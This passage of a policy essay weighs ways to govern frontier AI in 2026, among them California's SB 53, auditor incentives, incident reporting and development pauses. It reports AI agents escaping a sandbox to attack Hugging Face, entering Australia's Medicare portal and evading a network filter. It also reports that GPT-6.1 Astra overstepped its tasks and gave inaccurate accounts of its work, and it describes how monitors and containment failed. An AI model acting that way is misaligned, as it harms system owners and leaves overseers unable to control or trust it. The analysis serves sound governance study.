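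- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as "large". The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. This protection may be as useful as the fines, since Duball mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about model security months before the attack on Hugging Face.

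SB 53 avoids part of the pacing problem by setting a duty in law and leaving the technical content to companies. Each company must write a framework and follow it. It can add a test for a new danger within days, but it can also remove one. The law wouldn't stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, though the company would have to publish the change and its reasons.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this design as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence. The state also gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims, and uses what it learns to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

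In their review, Ziosi and her co-authors found that much was still unsettled almost a year after the law took effect, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks need to be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California must get better at evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two concern verification, and this evidence suggests that California has so far been better at trusting companies than at checking what they do. Some of the co-authors have since moved to jobs at Anthropic and at the emergency office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all detached from it.

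An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. A court settling the dispute would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

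The statutory definitions are most likely to become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from later training. He also puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. If that means developers need a fifth as much computing power each year for the same result, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $2 \times 10^{25}$ next year and $4 \times 10^{24}$ the year after. An equally capable model could then fall below California's threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models from smaller companies would rise above it as everyone used more computing power.

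Ball prefers to regulate companies, including all their models and internal practices. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue test. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any update.

### Who hires the auditor

The FTC and state attorneys general have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Outside auditors could supply the expertise, and two state bills use them in different ways. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to a framework like California's, so the auditor helps the state check duties the developer already has. California's SB 813, as debated in 2025, would have made oversight optional. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection if sued for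 harm.

Ball's proposal follows the second route, and he was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that promoted SB 813. It would work like this:

1. A legislature passes a law allowing private governance bodies, and the government authorises and supervises several of them.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one.
3. The body sets technical standards and verifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
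4. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model can't sue the developer in tort, the part of law that covers injuries and damage.

The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks they could adapt faster than a central regulator, and that competition would show which approach works. Since joining is voluntary, the scheme also has to compete with ordinary law, and developers would stay out if it were badly designed.

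Competition could equally reward the most lenient auditor. Ball includes safeguards against this, but credit ratings give reason for concern. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies also had government recognition. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could take their business elsewhere. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

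*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested changes to pollution auditing at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where audits were required every year. Normally each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

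Under the Joint Commitment, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. The signatories could adopt the experiment's better arrangement without a new law by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors and has a second team repeat some of their tests. Rechecking would probably work less well for AI, because two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again in an afternoon. It would still catch an auditor who hadn't run the tests.

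The legal protection is harder to justify. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks AI's harms can be reduced only with measures that include "robust legal liability". If a certificate blocks lawsuits and the auditor was careless, victims lose the one check that didn't depend on the auditor. Ball limits the protection to misuse by users, so a developer could still face a lawsuit if its own agents break into someone's systems. OpenAI already faces one over Hugging Face. Ball joined OpenAI after writing the proposal.

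### Trials under relaxed rules

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. Sandboxes let regulators see how a product behaves before they write a permanent rule, which is close to the small trial that Gans recommends.

In January 2026, Utah used its sandbox to let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs using AI, without a doctor making each decision. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work alone. This is a sensible way to stage access, and the condition is clear. But even 250 renewals without a mistake would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in every 100,000 renewals, so somebody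 has to keep checking a sample after the system starts working alone.

Most evidence on regulatory sandboxes is about the companies in them. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms in the British sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than similar firms outside it. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention. The study doesn't show whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules.

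Regulatory sandboxes offer little to a frontier developer in the United States. A company enters one to be exempted from a rule, such as the rule that only a licensed professional may prescribe, but it needs no licence to train or release a general-purpose model. Sandboxes also depend on harm staying inside the trial, so they suit a prescription system with a fixed list of drugs far better than an agent that can get onto the internet on its own.

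### Speed against force

| Instrument | How fast people can make it | How they can revise it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Weeks | The signatories and the White House agree a change | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No stated penalty |
| Paris call | Unclear; no timetable for carrying it out | The signatories agree a change | Independent testers, to an unsettled extent | No stated penalty |
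| Dumfries House Principles | Under three months | Further talks | Nobody | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A year from the veto of SB 1047 to signature | Companies rewrite frameworks; the legislature changes duties and definitions | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Licensed private auditors | A statute first, then standards | Each body updates its own standards | The licensed body, under government supervision | Loss of certification and legal protection |
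| Sandbox | One agreement at a time, once a statute allows it | Regulator and company renegotiate | The regulator | The company loses its exemption |

The agreements of autumn 2026 were quick to make but have almost nothing in the table's last column. Statutes take longer but have penalties. SB 53 is the best compromise in the table because its main duties (to publish a plan, follow it, tell the truth and report incidents) are rules about conduct, like the judge's rule on citations. The parts that can be changed are in company documents, which a company might revise for its own convenience. Independent auditors, paid from a common fund, would reduce that danger more than another set of principles.

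### The Medicare portal

Incident reporting should be the easiest duty to write, since it requires no forecast of what models will be able to do, but it can still fail. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. AI Central describes the intrusion as part of a longer pattern in which OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases on their own.

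Reporting deadlines normally run from the day a developer discovers an incident, and it isn't clear when OpenAI discovered this one. The table compares three rules. The EU figure comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models and applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, doesn't take effect until January 2027.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due date if OpenAI knew on 18 June | Notice on 10 September was on time only if OpenAI found out on or after |
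|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 3 July | 26 August |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 23 June | 5 September |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 21 June | 7 September |

The deadline may never have applied, however, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that entered a health portal and hurt nobody would probably fit none of these categories unless it had also deceived OpenAI. If it did fit, OpenAI would have had to tell an office in California, but SB 53 does not require a developer to warn the owner of the system that its model entered.

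The voluntary agreements wouldn't have filled the gap. Under the Joint Commitment, companies should keep models from hacking other systems, but any report goes to the board. The Paris call includes early warnings but doesn't specify how early they should come.

To cover this case, a reporting duty would have to apply to any unauthorised access, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have perhaps 72 hours to tell the system's owner, who could then look for stolen data and fix the vulnerability. The developer would also have to report to a regulator soon afterwards and provide a fuller account once staff had investigated. If the deadline were counted from the earliest possible date, Australia would have known by 21 June instead of in September.

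Such a duty would produce many reports of minor events that officials would have to sort, which is one of the problems Ziosi and her co-authors raise. It would also give companies a reason not to look too closely, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when they find something. American aviation partly addresses this second problem by letting pilots usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA. Regulators therefore hear about near misses that nobody else would have noticed. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports quickly. It would also need to require developers to keep and review logs of what their agents do on the internet, because otherwise companies that monitored their agents less would have fewer incidents to report.

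## Can development be slowed to give rules time to form?

If developers took longer over each new model, legislators who need two years to write a reporting requirement would fall less far behind. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments until they had rules for doing them safely. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work.

### What biologists did in the 1970s

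By 1974, molecular biologists had learned to combine pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They saw large benefits but feared that a harmless bacterium might pick up cancer-causing genes and escape from an ordinary city laboratory. That year, Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Most of the field complied.

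In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a framework for judging risks and containing experiments. In June 1976, nearly two years after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines on that framework. The guidelines applied to researchers whose work the NIH funded.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the scientists' restraint was only a small part of what followed. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened to ban the experiments completely if it couldn't agree on acceptable rules. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular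 laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The city adopted its ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules at least didn't drive the work away.

The pause worked partly because it covered only certain experiments, while the rest of biology carried on. The scientists also had a definite question to answer: how to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory. Researchers who ignored the NIH guidelines risked losing their funding. Hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique yet, so a delay cost few people money.

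AI has few of these advantages. Private companies fund frontier models and profit from them, so no public funder can make them follow a guideline. A narrow pause is hard to design because the training that makes a model better at fixing software also makes it better at attacking it. Containment is also less dependable, as the events of July 2026 showed. AI does share one advantage, which is that only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so few would have to agree to a pause.

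### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models without their usual safeguards, in a sandbox that should have kept them off the open internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models got out through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its research clusters, OpenAI then stopped all runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a restricted form, and checked the remaining projects one by one before they could resume.

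OpenAI's 7 August warning about Astra's cyber capability gave the company a second reason to slow down. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was also on hold, and remained so until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

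During the August pause, OpenAI wrote stricter rules for its own research. Programs that execute model-written code now need stronger isolation, and a single breach should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI used to monitor only some of the runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

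Others in the industry also wanted a slower pace. AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that slowing down could provide a year or two for safety research and testing. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Four days later, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

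An incident on 20 September tested the August rules. A model in training was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog when it got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not yet have a dependable way to act on the warning. An automatic stop failed to trigger, staff were confused about what to do, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

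OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September breach, and gave models stored copies of web pages to train on. The AI agents that test its containment found flaws in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, including one in Brotli, a compression tool. Brotli's maintainers released a fix, which also benefited the many other organisations that use the tool.

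These repairs still depend heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's internal controls. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not confirmed every repair.

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's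 head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up at every obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" and more likely to overstep.

Customers could also use the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. They could expect any agent to ask before it goes beyond its task and to report truthfully what it did. But OpenAI applied this standard only to the model's release. It plans to build later versions from the same base model, and it didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

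In mid-November OpenAI named the four groups that would send in assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. California sued OpenAI that same week. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports.

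By late November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to an Axios report summarised by Business Standard. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. As of early December, it was too soon to know what rules would come of the pause.

### Four ways to set a slower pace

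All these pauses were responses to something that had already gone wrong or failed a test. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has described four planned ways to slow a frontier developer. In the table, "compute" means computing power.

| Option | The project's example | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No work on improving frontier capabilities; all compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
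| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes |
| Lag | AI research uses models from nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk threshold | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The compute floors would leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable. An inspector could check the first three options largely from records. The fourth option limits what people care about, but nobody knows how to measure it. The example threshold is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran the full 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%, because $1 - 0.99^{36} \approx 0.30$.

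### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator could meet two requirements at once. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI. The second is a deadline that requires each level of capability to arrive within 12 months of when it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether both are possible depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

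Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The monthly hazard at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of operating a model of that capability, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each further gain in capability. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard.

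A pause sets $\dot{F}$ to zero and removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first danger continues because the existing model is still running. If nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, it only adds months of exposure to the first danger and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

Gan tests the two promises with numbers taken mostly from the AI Futures Project:

1. The final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research, which would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard about 57-fold.
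2. A 57-fold cut requires $S = \ln 57 \approx 4.05$. With all compute going to safety research, $S$ grows by at most 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay.
4. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$ times as productive as Gan's fitted value.

Even that isn't quite enough, because the second step leaves no compute for building the models. Gan therefore describes another policy, in which the developer puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Since compute quadruples in a year, the developer can do the same research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This policy satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted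 value.

At that productivity the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Both figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not forecasts. The project put the risk at full speed at 75%, and Gan scaled the hazards to match. He fitted the productivity to the project's judgement that a system of outside risk assessment would cut the risk to about 40%. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

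The required productivity of 0.57 is a more robust figure than the 8%. If the full-speed risk is lower, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same. But the 0.57 still depends on the assumed periods of 18 and 12 months and on an untested account of how safety research works.

In the model, the effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. If development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A pause that begins in the final month or so raises the risk, because the AI is by then dangerous to keep running and little development remains to be made safer. Waiting can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If safety research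 is three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9, which a government could easily miss if it waits for unmistakable danger.

Gan assumes that the developer obeys, that compute keeps growing regardless of the rule, and that the danger ends once the final model is complete. Someone would also have to measure the hazard. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is a little easier for the regulator to enforce, because it caps a technology's scale rather than its risk.

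### Who uses the time

Safety knowledge in Gan's model consists of technical methods, but his point about idle pauses applies equally to rules. A month's delay doesn't help a school or a court unless somebody there is working on a rule. In the 1970s the biologists, the NIH and the Cambridge board each had a document to write. In 2026 OpenAI's staff had one too, and they produced real safeguards in a few weeks. But those safeguards cover OpenAI's own research systems, not what a customer may do with an agent, and no outside body had the task of writing rules for customers during the pauses.

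Slower releases matter more for norms of use than slower training does. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers got more time with GPT-6 Astra and so more chance to watch one another, which Bicchieri thinks a norm needs. A two-week gap in training that no customer notices gives them almost no extra chance to do this.

### Rivals, downloads and lost benefits

The most common objection is that a developer that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He thinks the companies behind the leaders have huge incentives to push past safety concerns, much as the weaker teams do in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic's pause in November suggests that a close rival may slow down too. But the two companies paused at different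 times and for their own reasons, not under an agreement, and nothing obliges Google, Meta or xAI to join them.

The same objection applies to countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stood still. If so, the August and September pauses, 25 days in all, used up little of the lead, but a year's pause would use up all of it. The estimate is a judgement and could be badly wrong. If the leader could accept a delay of only six months, Gan's formula would require a productivity of at least $17.2/24 \approx 0.72$ instead of 0.57, and a regulator would have even less reason to be confident of keeping both promises.

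Open-weight models limit how long any pause can help. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best models. If their developers kept working while the leaders paused, anyone might be able to download a model equal to the paused frontier within about four months. A longer pause would therefore also have to cover open-weight developers. DeepSeek's new policy might help a little, because a DeepSeek model that caught up with a paused frontier would move to the company's highest level, where the conditions for publishing weights are strictest. But DeepSeek would judge its own model, and other developers have made no such promise.

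Slowing down also delays the benefits of better AI, which is Bostrom's main reason for wanting any pause to be short. Under Gan's policy of learning first, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research were as productive as his fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Good evidence about which kinds of safety research are effective would therefore reduce the loss from a slowdown. Customers lost far less in the actual pauses of 2026, because OpenAI stopped work on future models while people kept using the current ones, though OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its own research.

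### A president who refuses

President Trump has resisted calls to slow American AI development because he thinks China would benefit, according to the conservative opinion article *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (RedState, 2026). His administration lets companies submit powerful models for government review before release, but doesn't require it. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a bill to pause AI development, which Trump would presumably veto.

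RedState and Jackson draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. RedState sees a company that tested its model, found it inadequate and gave up a product even though no law required it to. Jackson agrees that the decision was right, but thinks no private company should make it. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

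One good decision is weak evidence for relying on companies, especially as OpenAI had to pause twice in two months to fix its own containment. Jackson's alternative would need a law, and a federal one is unlikely while Trump holds his view. California's lawsuit could still lead to court orders about how OpenAI develops its models, though it might take years. OpenAI says it will argue for common international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

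On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Biologists took twice as long to get from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines.
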